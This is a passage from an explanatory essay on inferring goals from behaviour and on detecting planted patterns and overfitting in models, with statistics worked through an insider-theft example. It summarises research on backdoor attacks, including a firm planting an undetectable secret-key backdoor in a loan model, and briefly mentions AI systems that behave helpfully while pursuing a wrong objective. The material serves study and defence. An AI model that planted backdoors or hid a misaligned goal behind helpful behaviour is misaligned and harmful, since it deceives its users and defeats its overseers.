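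The company could make the same mistake with Keller. Her week of access is far more probable if she is planning a theft than if she opened files at random, but people don't open files at random. The realistic alternatives to theft are a new project, a handover before a holiday, or backup software running under her name.

### A formula for goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) also builds on Dennett, but it measures how strongly behaviour points to a goal instead of giving the probability that a system is an agent. Its measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), starts from a utility function U, which scores each outcome by how well it meets the goal.

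They then ask how an agent with that goal would behave at every possible level of competence. For each level, they choose the most random behaviour that still achieves it, so that the model assumes nothing about the agent beyond its goal and its skill. For a single decision, this gives the softmax function again:

m(d | s) = exp(β × U(d, s)) / Σ exp(β × U(d′, s))

Here s is the situation, d is the chosen option, U(d, s) is the expected utility of that option, and the sum runs over all the options. β sets the level of competence. At β = 0 the choices are random, and as β grows, the probability of choosing the best option approaches 1.

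MEG is the average advantage of the best such model over random guessing:

MEG = maximum over m of E[ Σ ( ln m(d | s) − ln(1/n) ) ]

The sum is over the decisions, n is the number of options at each decision, and E is the average over the system's actual behaviour.

Their example is a mouse that can go left or right, with cheese on one side. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, and cheese is worth +1 and no cheese −1, the model that fits best has β = ln 2 and also gives the cheese a probability of 80%. Its average log probability is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50, compared with ln 0.5 = −0.69 for random guessing, so MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese has a MEG of 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options.

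Ten moves towards a door, each the single best of four options, give a MEG score of 10 × ln 4 = 13.9. This is the natural logarithm of 1,048,576, which is how many times more probable the moves are under a perfectly reliable agent with that known goal than under random walking. A walker that drifted steadily in the same direction would also score 13.9. MacDermott and colleagues interpret MEG as the evidence for goal-directed behaviour over purely random behaviour, so a high score doesn't rule out a mechanism such as steady drift.

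The score also depends on how difficult the goal is. In one experiment, enlarging the target area in a small grid world lowered the score of the best behaviour, because more ways of moving would have succeeded. Similarly, opening many files is weak evidence of an aim that almost any working week would serve.

The choice of outcome to measure matters even more. If a system's own actions count as the outcome, any system that always acts the same way in the same situation gets the maximum score, because some utility function rewards exactly those actions. MacDermott and colleagues therefore think that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards its own text would reveal little. They also prove that if a system can influence a distant outcome only through intermediate steps, it scores at least as high for the steps as for the outcome. For example, a walker who wants coffee and can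 get it only by going through the door scores at least as high for going through the door as for getting the coffee.

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, define goal-directedness as a likelihood ratio between two ways of producing behaviour. The first picks a reward at random and finds nearly optimal behaviour for it, and the second picks the behaviour itself at random. They train a classifier to tell the two apart. When the classes are equally common, the odds computed from its calibrated output equal the ratio, as when Keller's 0.97 gave a ratio of 32.

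In Xu and Rivera's tests in small artificial environments, the most useful clue was whether the system chose actions that left it where it was, which goal-directed systems tended to avoid. They also tested language models, but in that case the classifier distinguished models trained on one token per text from models trained on every token. It could still separate them to some extent on a new dataset, though this difference in training is very different from a difference in aims.

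### Moving the door

To tell the agent from the drift, an experimenter has to create a situation in which they would behave differently, because both could produce any number of steps in a straight line.

Suppose someone moves the door to the opposite end of the corridor, in full view of the walker. An agent heading for the door steps towards its new position with probability 0.9. A drifting walker does so only by error, with probability 0.1/3 if errors are equally likely in the other three directions. Each step towards the new position multiplies the odds that the walker is an agent by 27. These odds start at 1 to 25, are roughly even after one such step, and reach 29 to 1 after two. A step in the old direction divides them by 27.

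Turning round rules out the simple drift but not other mechanisms. A toy car that steers towards a magnet in the door would turn round too. If the experimenter blocks the direct route, the car will push against the barrier, whereas an agent that knows another way will take it. Someone could build a car that also drives around barriers, but each new ability lengthens the mechanical description, while "it is trying to reach the door" stays the same length.

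A failure to adapt is harder to interpret. The walker may not have noticed that the door moved, or may have been heading for the place where it used to stand.

MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that MEG describes behaviour only under the conditions tested. They suggest that interventions might distinguish true goals from spurious ones that happen to fit the behaviour, but leave this to future work.

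In Keller's case, the company could block removable drives and see whether she finds another way to copy the files. Suppose 60% of people planning a theft would do so within a week, and that the same would happen in 2% of innocent weeks with logs like hers. If she finds another way within the week, the likelihood ratio is 30, which raises the odds of theft from the base-rate-corrected 0.0324 to 0.97, a probability of about 49%.

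The 2% is plausible if the innocent explanation is backup software. It is too low if Keller has a deadline and a client waiting for the files, because an honest employee will also look for another way to send them. If 20% of innocent weeks would show the same change, the likelihood ratio is only 3, and the probability of theft is about 9%. Adapting to an obstacle is evidence that Keller wants to move the files, but it doesn't establish why. The company needs a test that would distinguish theft from a deadline, such as offering her an approved way to send the files to the client.

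### Aims and rationality

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue that even a complete record of someone's behaviour does not determine what they want. They explain behaviour using a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and contains all the person's skills and biases. A reward function and planner fit the record if the planner, given that reward function, produces the observed behaviour.

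For any behaviour and any reward, some planner makes them fit. The ten moves in the corridor fit all of these pairs:

- The walker wants to reach the door and chooses well.
- The walker wants to stay away from the door and makes the worst choice every time.
- The walker wants nothing and moves by habit.
- The walker wants to make exactly these moves, for their own sake.

Scientists normally deal with an excess of theories by preferring simple ones, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description, and argue that the preference for short programs doesn't help:

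1. A short program can turn any fitting pair back into the behaviour, by applying the planner to the reward. No fitting pair can therefore be much simpler than the behaviour itself.
2. A short program can also turn the behaviour into an absurd pair, such as "make these moves whatever the reward is". The absurd pairs are therefore close to the simplest possible.
3. A sensible pair needs extra detail about the person's biases. For example, people offer more for goods after seeing an irrelevant high number, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's aims would have to specify such differences.
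4. Reversing both the reward and the planner adds only two minus signs. "Wants the door and chooses well" is therefore about as simple as "hates the door and chooses badly".

The third step is a conjecture supported by examples rather than a proof. The other steps depend on a reasonable programming language, since someone could design a language that gives any chosen explanation a very short program. The fourth step does not rely on the third, so a reader who rejects the conjecture still has to explain how to rule out the reversed pair.

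Moving the door also won't distinguish a walker who wants it and chooses well from one who hates it and always chooses badly. Interventions can only separate explanations that predict different behaviour, and these two predict the same steps wherever the door is. The likelihood ratio between them is therefore 1 in every layout of the corridor.

Whether this matters depends on the decision. If the company only wants to keep its files, it needs the same locks under either explanation. But the difference matters a lot to anyone who wants to help the walker or judge Keller. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show that, whatever a helper does, the loss under some possible reward is at least half the worst possible loss.

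They propose adding "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want and how they tend to reason. They point out that people often agree about each other's aims, which would be impossible without such shared assumptions. Some earlier methods assume that people choose better options more often than worse ones. Others model particular biases, such as planning only a few steps ahead, and infer those biases together with the person's aims. Varying the environment also removes much of the ambiguity, as long as the person acts optimally in every environment.

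*Agents and Devices* relies on an assumption of this kind when it models agents as mostly taking the best move. MEG doesn't require a choice between the reversed pairs, because it allows β to be negative. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese gets the same score, 0.69, as one that always runs towards it. MEG therefore measures how strongly the behaviour depends on the cheese, but not whether the mouse likes it.

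The problem is more tractable when two aims lead to the same behaviour only for now. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out that an AI system with the wrong objective may still behave helpfully because helpfulness serves that objective. As long as it does, the system's good behaviour is about as probable under the wrong objective as under the right one. Unlike the reversed pairs, these two aims would lead to different behaviour in a situation where helpfulness no longer served the wrong objective. The paper describes current evidence of deliberate scheming by AI systems as limited and hard to interpret without clear hypotheses, controls or knowledge of the underlying mechanism.

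### Is a goal in the eye of the beholder?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a measure like MEG shows how well a formal model fits a system, not a property of the system.

One of their objections is that the definition is too permissive. If a mouse searches a grid that contains no cheese, every strategy is equally good, so random wandering looks the same as a determined search. They conclude that, unless the definition is qualified further, any agent counts as directed towards anything it cannot influence.

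If no choice affects the utility, all options have the same expected utility, and softmax gives each the same probability whatever the value of β. The model is then identical to random guessing and MEG is zero, so the formula doesn't have this consequence. MacDermott and colleagues prove this for any goal that a system can't affect. Rajcic and Søgaard reply in a footnote that zero is also the highest possible score in this case, so all behaviours are equally goal-directed. That is true, but they all score zero because none of them is evidence of the goal. The mouse may still want cheese, but an observer would have to put some in the grid to find out.

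Their objection about precision is more serious. A mouse that runs to the cheese might want this piece, any piece, something yellow, or food before nightfall. Adding another condition makes any goal more specific, and they see no general way to decide where to stop. Experiments can settle some of these questions one at a time, for instance by replacing the cheese with something else yellow, but not all of them, because the list of possible conditions never ends. Still, an observer can have strong evidence that the walker is heading for the door without knowing whether it would accept a different door.

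They also consider two mice that react to each other. Each mouse's best move then depends on the other's strategy, and the calculations soon become too large to carry out. An observer can still measure one mouse by treating the other's strategy as part of the environment, but the result holds only until the other mouse changes its strategy. Keller might likewise behave differently once she realises security is watching.

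Finally, Rajcic and Søgaard looked for goals inside trained models. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two artificial tasks, and then trained classifiers to identify the task from a network's raw parameters. The classifiers did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that the parameters don't directly encode goals, but they acknowledge that the choice of classifier may explain the result. The parameters determine everything a network outputs, so running each network on examples from both tasks would be a fairer test of which task it had learned.

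The two sides are closer than the title suggests. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that such measures can be useful if researchers state their assumptions and apply them in suitable settings, and MacDermott and colleagues warn that MEG reflects only the evidence in the chosen variables. The observer chooses the hypotheses and their prior probabilities, and the corridor example shows how much the result depends on that choice. But once these are fixed, anyone who repeats the calculation will get 3,700 to 1 against random walking and 1 to 25 against drift.

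### Recognising a planted pattern

Evidence that someone planted a pattern lies in the dataset or the model. Researchers have mostly studied one type of planted pattern, the backdoor. An attacker adds a distinctive feature, called a trigger, to a small share of the training examples so that the model learns to associate it with a particular class. The attacker can then make the model predict that class by adding the trigger to any input.

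Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, argue that without assumptions about the data or the attack, nobody can tell a planted trigger from a natural feature. They pasted hats onto some of the cat pictures in ImageNet and left the labels alone, since the pictures still showed cats. The trained model tended to classify pictures of other things as cats when the researchers added a hat. A set of photographs that nobody had tampered with could also happen to contain many cats in hats.

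Some triggers arise without an attacker. A model trained on the ordinary ImageNet pictures will often answer "tennis ball" if someone adds a small tennis ball to an unrelated image. Such examples are not a formal proof, but they illustrate why there is no general likelihood ratio for planting. To compute one, we would need to know how often such a feature occurs when nobody has planted it.

Defences therefore rely on assumptions, and Khaddaj and colleagues list the common ones along with attacks that violate them. Some defences assume that tampered examples form a separate cluster in the model's internal values, but an attacker who knows this can avoid creating one. Others assume that the trigger is small, but it can be a large object such as a hat. Others assume that tampered examples don't help the model on clean data, but they can help if their labels are correct.

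They themselves assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. A feature is strong if adding one more training example that contains it greatly changes the model's output on other examples that contain it. To estimate strength, they trained 100,000 models on random halves of a dataset. In seven of the eight attacks they tested on CIFAR-10, the estimated strength separated tampered from clean examples with an AUC of at least 0.97.

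In the remaining attack, the AUC was only 0.61. The attacker had altered 5% of the images, so even half of the dataset contained enough triggers for the model to learn the pattern fully, and adding one more trigger made no difference. With random subsets of 30% of the dataset, the AUC rose to 0.99.

They then removed the most suspicious 10% of the training images (20% in that difficult case) and retrained the models. Before this, the models correctly classified 11% to 76% of images with the trigger, depending on the attack; afterwards, they correctly classified 83% to 85%. Their accuracy on ordinary images fell by about 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points.

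This is a good defence, but it doesn't detect intent, because every dataset has a strongest feature, whether or not anyone has tampered with the data. Khaddaj and colleagues justify their assumption by arguing that any stronger feature would itself make a better trigger, so a defender has no reason to single out the weaker one. That makes sense for protecting a model, but finding out whether a colleague framed Keller requires evidence about how the records were produced, such as edit histories and login locations.

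An attacker who trains the model has even more power. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside firm to train a model for approving loans. The firm returns an accurate model but keeps a secret key. With the key, the firm can find a tiny change to any application, such as a slightly different loan amount, that will get the application approved.

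They prove two main results, both of which depend on standard cryptographic assumptions about which problems computers can't solve efficiently. First, the firm can build a backdoored version of any model, and someone who can only submit inputs has no practical way to find even one on which the two versions differ. Second, for certain simple types of model, the backdoor stays hidden even from someone who has the training data and every parameter. To plant this second kind of backdoor, the firm runs the prescribed training procedure on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers the procedure uses.

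For those models, a clean result from any efficient test is almost equally likely with or without a backdoor, so it provides almost no evidence about whether one exists. The bank would do better to control the training process, for example by supplying the random numbers itself and requiring proof that the firm used them. It could also add random noise to each application to disrupt the tiny changes, but a firm that expects this can design its backdoor to withstand the noise.

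These results don't extend to attackers who can influence a model only through the labels of its training examples. Kaneko (2026) considers this case in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*. If ordinary training can teach the model a secret rule for recognising triggers, then a defender with equally many correctly labelled examples can run the same training and recover the rule.

The defender must already have examples known to contain the trigger, so the proof covers reconstructing a rule, not discovering that one exists. A company would need to have already caught the colleague tampering with some of Keller's records before it could use them to learn what the other altered records might look like.

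## Experiments with pure noise: how overfitting produces confidence

A model can also learn meaningless patterns that nobody planted in the data. Researchers study this by training models on data that contains no real patterns.

### Training on random labels

The best-known experiment of this kind is by Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They took the 50,000 training photographs of CIFAR-10 and gave each one a label drawn at random from the ten classes, so that a frog might be labelled "truck". They then trained standard networks on these labels without changing the training settings. They did the same with ImageNet's 1.28 million training images. These are the results with the usual safeguards against overfitting switched off:

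| Data | Labels | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | True | 100% | 85.75% | 10% |
| CIFAR-10 | Random | 100% | 9.78% | 10% |
| ImageNet | True | 99.53% | 59.80% | 0.1% |
| ImageNet | Random | 95.20% | 0.11% | 0.1% |

Training on random labels took only slightly longer than training on the true ones. The networks even fitted images of random pixels. When Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the CIFAR-10 labels, the networks fitted every label, and test accuracy declined steadily as the share of random labels grew. A network can therefore learn a real pattern and memorise noise in the same training run.

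The experiment ruled out simple versions of a then-common explanation for the success of large networks, that something about their design or training kept them from fitting noise. The network and its settings were identical in both CIFAR-10 rows, so they can't by themselves explain why only one model works on new images. Regularisation, which covers safeguards such as weight decay, usually improved test accuracy, but most networks could still fit random labels when it was used, and they did well on true labels without it.

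Even a fairly small network can memorise a dataset. Zhang and colleagues proved that a two-layer ReLU network with 2n + d weights can reproduce any labels for n examples with d features each, so 10,300 weights are enough for 5,000 employee-weeks with 300 features.

Researchers still dispute why networks that fit their training data perfectly often do well on new data. Many argue that training favours the simplest of the models that fit. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, object that this argument draws its support from an older result about something different. Classical theory proves that if a whole class of models is simple enough, training error is probably close to the error on new data. No such theorem connects the simplicity of an individual model to its performance. Zhang and colleagues had already found a case that doesn't fit the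 argument. Models with smaller weights are commonly counted as simpler, but preparing a set of handwritten digit images differently raised the size of the weights from about 220 to 390 while halving the test error.

### What the confidence means

On CIFAR-10, the networks' training loss fell to zero even with random labels. Even an average log loss of 0.01 corresponds to a typical confidence of e⁻⁰·⁰¹, or 0.99, so the networks were almost certain of the random labels.

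With ten equally likely random labels, each label has a probability of 0.1 whatever the image shows, and a model that always assigned 0.1 to every label would have an average loss of ln 10, or 2.30. The networks got below that on the training images because no two images were the same, so they could memorize each image's label. Their confidence on a training image shows only which label that image had in the training data. On new images they were right a tenth of the time, so any average confidence above 0.1 would have been too high.

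The company should therefore check whether Keller's week, or a near copy of it, was among the training records. If it was, and somebody had labelled it "theft", the 0.97 may just reflect that label. A perfect fit to the rest of the training data wouldn't help the company tell, since the CIFAR-10 network reached 100% training accuracy with both true and random labels.

Orderly structure inside a model doesn't prove that its training labels were meaningful either. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) shows that the weights of networks trained on random labels line up with the main directions in which the input images vary. Pre-training on random labels sometimes helped a network learn a real task later and sometimes hindered it.

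### The permutation test

The same idea gives developers a test of their own model. Suppose the company has held out 20 theft weeks and 500 other weeks, and its model scores an AUC of 0.63 on them. To find out how easily chance could produce that score, the company can run a permutation test:

1. Train the model as usual and record its score on the held-out records.
2. Shuffle the labels, so that each record keeps its features but receives the label of some other record.
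3. Train a new model from scratch on the shuffled data, in exactly the same way, and record its score.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, say m = 99.
5. Count how many shuffled runs scored at least as high as the real one, and call this number b.
6. Compute the p-value, p = (b + 1)/(m + 1).

If three of the 99 shuffled runs reach 0.63 or more, p = 4/100 = 0.04. If features and labels are unrelated, the real labels are one more random arrangement. The real score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 4% chance of landing in the top four.

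Many researchers compute b/m instead, which here would give 0.03. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, explain why this small difference can matter. Suppose a geneticist tests 30,000 genes with 1,000 shuffles each, and none of the genes has any effect. By chance, about 30 of them will beat all of their shuffles, and b/m will give these a p-value of exactly zero. No correction for the number of tests can remove them, because zero multiplied by 30,000 is still zero. With (b + 1)/(m + 1), the smallest possible value is 1/1,001. (If some shuffles can repeat, the exact p-value is slightly lower, so the formula errs on the safe side.)

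A small p-value rejects only the hypothesis that features and labels are independent, which is how *Classifier Selection with Permutation Tests* (2017) states it. It doesn't show why they are related. If the company switched on detailed logging only for suspects, log length does predict the label in its records. Shuffling the labels breaks that link along with every other, so the shuffled models score around 0.5 and the real model easily passes the test. A model that relied on a leaked "account suspended" field would pass too, as would one trained on meaningless labels if the way people assigned them left traces in the inputs.

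A modified test can catch a shortcut that the company already suspects. In *Using permutations to detect, quantify and correct for confounding in machine learning*, Chaibub Neto (2018) shuffles labels only among records that share the same value of the suspected feature. The company would shuffle labels separately among staff with detailed logs and among everyone else. This preserves the link between logging and theft but breaks any further link between behaviour and theft.

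In one of Chaibub Neto's simulations, the model could detect only the suspected feature, and its AUC was about 0.75. Models trained on shuffled labels did just as well (p = 0.59). In another simulation, the features also carried a real signal. Models trained on shuffled labels scored close to 0.9 by using the suspected feature alone, but the model trained on the real labels reached about 0.98 (p < 0.0001).

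The method works only for features that someone has thought of and recorded. It also needs a mix of labels within the groups. If every known thief had detailed logs and nobody else did, shuffling within the groups would change nothing, and p would be 1 whether or not the thieves also behaved differently.

Shuffling can also reveal that a model recognises individuals. *Learning Disease vs Participant Signatures* (2017) considers medical data in which the same patient has records in both the training and test sets. Suppose the company splits its employee-weeks this way, then shuffles the labels by person, so that all of Keller's weeks get the same new label. A model that has learned to recognise Keller can then apply her random label from the training weeks to the test weeks. The shuffled models will score well above 0.5, which reveals the problem.

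### Choosing the best of many worthless models

Overfitting can also happen without any further training, when developers try many models on the same data and keep the best. Imagine strategies for predicting share prices, none of which has any skill. Measure each one's score in standard deviations from zero, so that a single worthless strategy scores zero on average. The expected score of the best one rises with the number of independent strategies:

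| Strategies tried | Expected best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 |

A strategy picked in advance would score above 3.24 by luck only about once in 1,700 attempts, but the best of 1,000 worthless strategies routinely scores that high.

The same arithmetic applies to the records of Keller's employer, which cover 20 theft weeks and 500 other weeks. With those numbers, the AUC of a worthless model has a standard deviation of about 0.066. If the developers try 1,000 unrelated worthless models, they can expect the best one to reach about 0.5 + 3.24 × 0.066 = 0.71. A permutation test would account for this selection only if the developers repeated the whole search after every shuffle. If they retrain only the winner, its 0.71 will wrongly look very unlikely to be luck.

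One remedy is to record every attempt and require a stronger result as the number of attempts grows. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026) measures strategies by their Sharpe ratio, the average return divided by its standard deviation. The researchers had logged 545 trials before they evaluated their planned strategies on 139 days of trading. Over such a short period, the best of 545 strategies with no skill would be expected to reach a daily Sharpe ratio of about 0.26 by chance, and none of the strategies in the study came close to that.

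Nikolopoulos (2026), in *Spurious Predictability in Financial Machine Learning*, simulated such searches on random returns. In each run, he picked the strategy with the most extreme score in either direction, since a trader can reverse a strategy that reliably loses money. He then measured the same strategy on later data that had played no part in the choice, a procedure called walk-forward testing, which also guards against leakage in time. The averages over 1,000 runs were as follows:

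| Strategies tried | Winner's score in the search | Winner's score on later data | Runs in which the winner looked significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 5.3% |
| 10 | 1.90 | 0.81 | 40.2% |
| 100 | 2.79 | 0.82 | 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 3.48 | 0.80 | 100% |

The scores in the table are absolute values, so even a single worthless strategy averages about 0.8. The strategy that scored highest out of 1,000 did no better than that on later data.

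In practice, many of the models in a search are near copies of one another, so 1,000 attempts count as fewer. Nikolopoulos estimates the effective number as

K_eff = K² / Σ rᵢⱼ²

where K is the number of models and the sum runs over the squared correlations between all pairs, including each model with itself. If the models are unrelated, the sum is K and K_eff equals K. If they are identical, the sum is K² and K_eff is 1. For 1,000 models with a correlation of 0.9 between any two, the sum is about 810,000 and K_eff is about 1.24.

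Turning predictions into decisions can undo much of this protection. Suppose a trader acts only on days when a model's score is more than two standard deviations from its average. Two models whose scores have a correlation of 0.9 agree closely on most days, but when one crosses the upper threshold, the other does too only about 60% of the time. In Nikolopoulos's simulation, this threshold raised the effective number of trials from 1.24 to 3.34 and the average winning score from 1.82 to 2.63. The company has the same problem if its developers compare near-identical models by their alerts at a high threshold.

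The effective number can still be much too low. When Nikolopoulos tuned 400 versions of a flexible model on random returns, K_eff was only 2.93, yet the best one looked significant in 88% of runs. The formula accounts for how similar the models are, but not for how closely each one can fit the noise.

He therefore recommends running the complete workflow, including data preparation and model selection, on artificial data that contain nothing to predict. In one case study, he trained a deep learning model to forecast the direction of SPY, a fund that follows the American stock market. The model triggered a trade whenever its score moved far enough from the middle, which happened on 69% of calm days and 89% of volatile ones. The difference arose because larger swings in the inputs produced more extreme scores, without better forecasts. When he ran the same workflow on simulated returns with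 no predictable direction, it also traded more often on volatile days (79%) than on calm ones (69%). On the real data, the model earned only 0.39% a year more than simply holding the fund, a difference that chance easily explains (p = 0.93).

Real patterns that seldom appear often fail such checks. In another simulation, Nikolopoulos added a real signal to the returns and looked for it in the later data. The procedure detected the strongest signal in every run when it was active after any move of more than one standard deviation, but when it was active only after moves of more than three, the detection rate fell to 6.5%, barely above the 5% expected from luck. Thefts are also rare, so a model that fails such a check may still have found a real pattern.

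### Why reused test sets did less damage than feared

The random-label networks had what *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018) calls training set overfitting, a gap between training accuracy and test accuracy. Choosing models by their test scores causes test set overfitting, a gap between accuracy on the test data and accuracy in the population the data came from. By the late 2010s, researchers had been comparing models on the same CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test images for almost a decade, so many suspected that part of the reported progress was luck.

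Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) checked this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* by building new test sets, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, far more than the sampling error of about one point.

The newest models lost the least accuracy, although they came out of the longest search and should have lost the most if selection had caused the drop. The best CIFAR-10 model fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, while an older method fell from 85.6% to 73.1%. Each additional point on the old test set went with about 1.7 additional points on the new CIFAR-10 set and 1.1 on the new ImageNet set, and the ranking of the models hardly changed. Recht and colleagues concluded that their new images were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest candidate images for ImageNet, accuracy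 returned almost exactly to its original level.

*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) attributes this resilience partly to the similarity of the competing models, the same effect that lowers K_eff. The paper also mentions that a new test set for MNIST, the collection of handwritten digits, showed no overfitting.

The size of the test set matters at least as much. ImageNet researchers usually compare models on 50,000 images. At an accuracy of 75%, the standard deviation from sampling is about 0.19 percentage points, so the best of 1,000 equally good and unrelated models would gain only about 0.6 points by luck. The real differences between models in the study reached tens of points. With the company's 20 theft weeks, luck would add 0.21 to an AUC of 0.5. The reassuring result from ImageNet therefore doesn't apply to Keller's case.

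### When memorising helps

*Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) argues that accurate prediction may depend on memorising individual examples, which sounds like pure overfitting. Informally, a training procedure memorises an example's label if the model predicts that label after training on the full dataset but probably wouldn't after training without that example.

Feldman starts from the fact that many datasets have a long tail of rare cases, some appearing only once. Perhaps only one thief in the company's records photographed documents on a screen, opening one file every 40 seconds. A model that doesn't learn from this record will miss the next thief who does the same. But the record might instead be a clerical error, and *SoK* (2023), a review of research on memorisation, notes that during training a mislabelled example is statistically indistinguishable from a useful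 rare one.

Memorising still beats guessing if most labels are right. Suppose 100 records each resemble no other record, and 80 of them are labelled correctly. A model that applies each label to the next similar case will be right 80% of the time, while a model that ignores these records and guesses between two classes will be right 50% of the time. If only 40 of the labels were correct, memorising would be worse than guessing. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) warns that memorising can hurt when many labels are wrong, and notes that it is unclear how far the theory applies to more typical datasets. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorised rare examples can also help a model handle new combinations of their features.

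Overconfidence is a separate problem. In the example, a prediction based on one memorised record should have a confidence of 0.8, but long training can push it close to 1. Following Feldman's definition, the company could check Keller's score by removing the record of the thief who photographed his screen, retraining the model and scoring her again. If her score drops from 0.97 to 0.30, it depended on that one record, and somebody should find out whether the record's label was right.

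### Signs of overfitting in the weights

All these checks need data or the ability to retrain the model. People who download a finished model often have neither. *Detecting overfitting in Neural Networks during long-horizon grokking using Random Matrix Theory* (Prakash and Martin, 2026) looked for traces of overfitting in the weights alone.

They studied small networks that show grokking, in which a model first memorises its training data and only much later begins to do well on new data. They then kept training for far longer than usual. On a task called modular addition (adding numbers that wrap around, like hours on a clock), the networks went through three phases:

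| Phase | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Traps per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before grokking | 100% | 40% | 0 |
| Grokking | 100% | 97% | 0 |
| Late training | 100% | 68% | 4.88 |

The last column gives the result of Prakash and Martin's diagnostic. The weights of a layer form a matrix W with N rows and M columns. The eigenvalues of WᵀW/N measure how strongly the layer amplifies inputs in M different directions. Prakash and Martin shuffle all the entries of W, then compute these eigenvalues. If the entries behave like ordinary independent random numbers with variance σ², then by the Marchenko–Pastur law nearly all the eigenvalues should lie between σ²(1 − √(M/N))² and σ²(1 + √(M/N))². With σ² = 1, N = 400 and M = 100, these limits are 0.25 and 2.25. Prakash and Martin call an eigenvalue well above the upper limit a Correlation Trap.

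Shuffling destroys the arrangement of the weights, so a trap must come from their values, for example from a few extremely large ones. A trap is therefore an indirect sign of overfitting. In the three settings tested, traps appeared when test accuracy began its late decline. In a network trained on 1,000 handwritten digits, weight decay reduced both the number of traps and the loss of accuracy.

A model without traps may still be badly overfitted. In the first row of the table, before grokking, the network had no traps, yet it fitted its training data perfectly and got most of the test cases wrong. The presence of traps is ambiguous too, because some have almost no effect and removing others lowers test accuracy further. To estimate a trap's influence without real data, Prakash and Martin replace it with a random vector and measure how much the model's outputs change on random inputs.

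They also found many traps in two open language models from OpenAI, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. They call this screening evidence that doesn't establish harmful overfitting, and they warn against using trap counts as general scores of quality or safety. Martin also develops WeightWatcher, the software that counts the traps, so it would be valuable for other researchers to replicate the results. Even a reliable count would describe whole layers of a model, so the company would still have to retrain the model without particular records to learn whether Keller's score came from memorising one of them.

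## Experiments with known artifacts: how shortcuts produce confidence

A data artifact usually runs through the whole dataset, including the held-out records, so retraining without a few records won't expose it. Researchers therefore study artifacts by creating them. They add a feature correlated with the label to the training data, train a model, and test it on data in which the feature and the label are unrelated. The fall in accuracy shows how much the model relied on the feature.

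### Coloured patches and marked digits

Kroeger and Bindschaedler (2025), in *Cluster Paths*, trained a small network to distinguish cats from dogs in CIFAR-10 photographs. In 90% of the training images, they pasted red patches onto cats and blue patches onto dogs, and they gave the rest randomly coloured patches. On test images with the same arrangement, the network was right 96.5% of the time. When they randomised the colours of all the patches, its accuracy fell to 54%, compared with 50% for guessing.

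Training on such data should produce high confidence. Kroeger and Bindschaedler sorted 10,000 of the images by the network's internal values. One group contained 4,572 images, almost all with a red patch, and 4,531 of them showed cats. A red patch meant a cat about 99% of the time, so a network that used only colour would minimise its loss by giving images with a red patch a 0.99 probability of being a cat. With random colours, red is equally common on cats and dogs, so the same network would still return 0.99 for a red patch but would be right half the time.

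The network may have learned some features of the animals that a red or blue patch overrides, although Kroeger and Bindschaedler conclude that it learned only the colours. Using colour alone, it would have scored about 95% on the first test (the 90% with a matching patch, plus half of the rest) and 50% on the second, and it did a little better on both. The difference matters because some repairs work only if a model has already learned the right features.

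In *Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries*, Schnake, Schöppenthau and colleagues (2026) took 5,000 handwritten digits from MNIST and marked the sixes in the training data, so that the mark correlated perfectly with the digit. Depending on the version of the experiment, the mark was a horizontal stripe, a dotted line in varying positions, or a small signature in the corner. They also marked 20% of the test images, spread evenly over all ten digits.

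Consider the most extreme shortcut this could produce, a model that recognises sixes only by the mark and all other digits by their shape. If each digit makes up a tenth of the test data, the model would get these results:

| Test images | Share of the test data | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Sixes with the mark | 2% | 100% |
| Sixes without the mark | 8% | 0% |
| Other digits with the mark | 18% | 0% |
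| Other digits without the mark | 72% | 100% |

Its overall accuracy would be 74%. On test data with the mark on every six and nowhere else, it would be 100%.

### Worst-group accuracy

Readers can't tell from the average of 74% that the model is wrong about every image in two of the four groups. Researchers therefore also report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy in the group where the model does worst. They usually form the groups by combining the label with the suspected feature, as in the table. The worst-group accuracy here is 0%, and it would still be 0% if the two difficult groups made up only 1% of the test data and the average were 99%.

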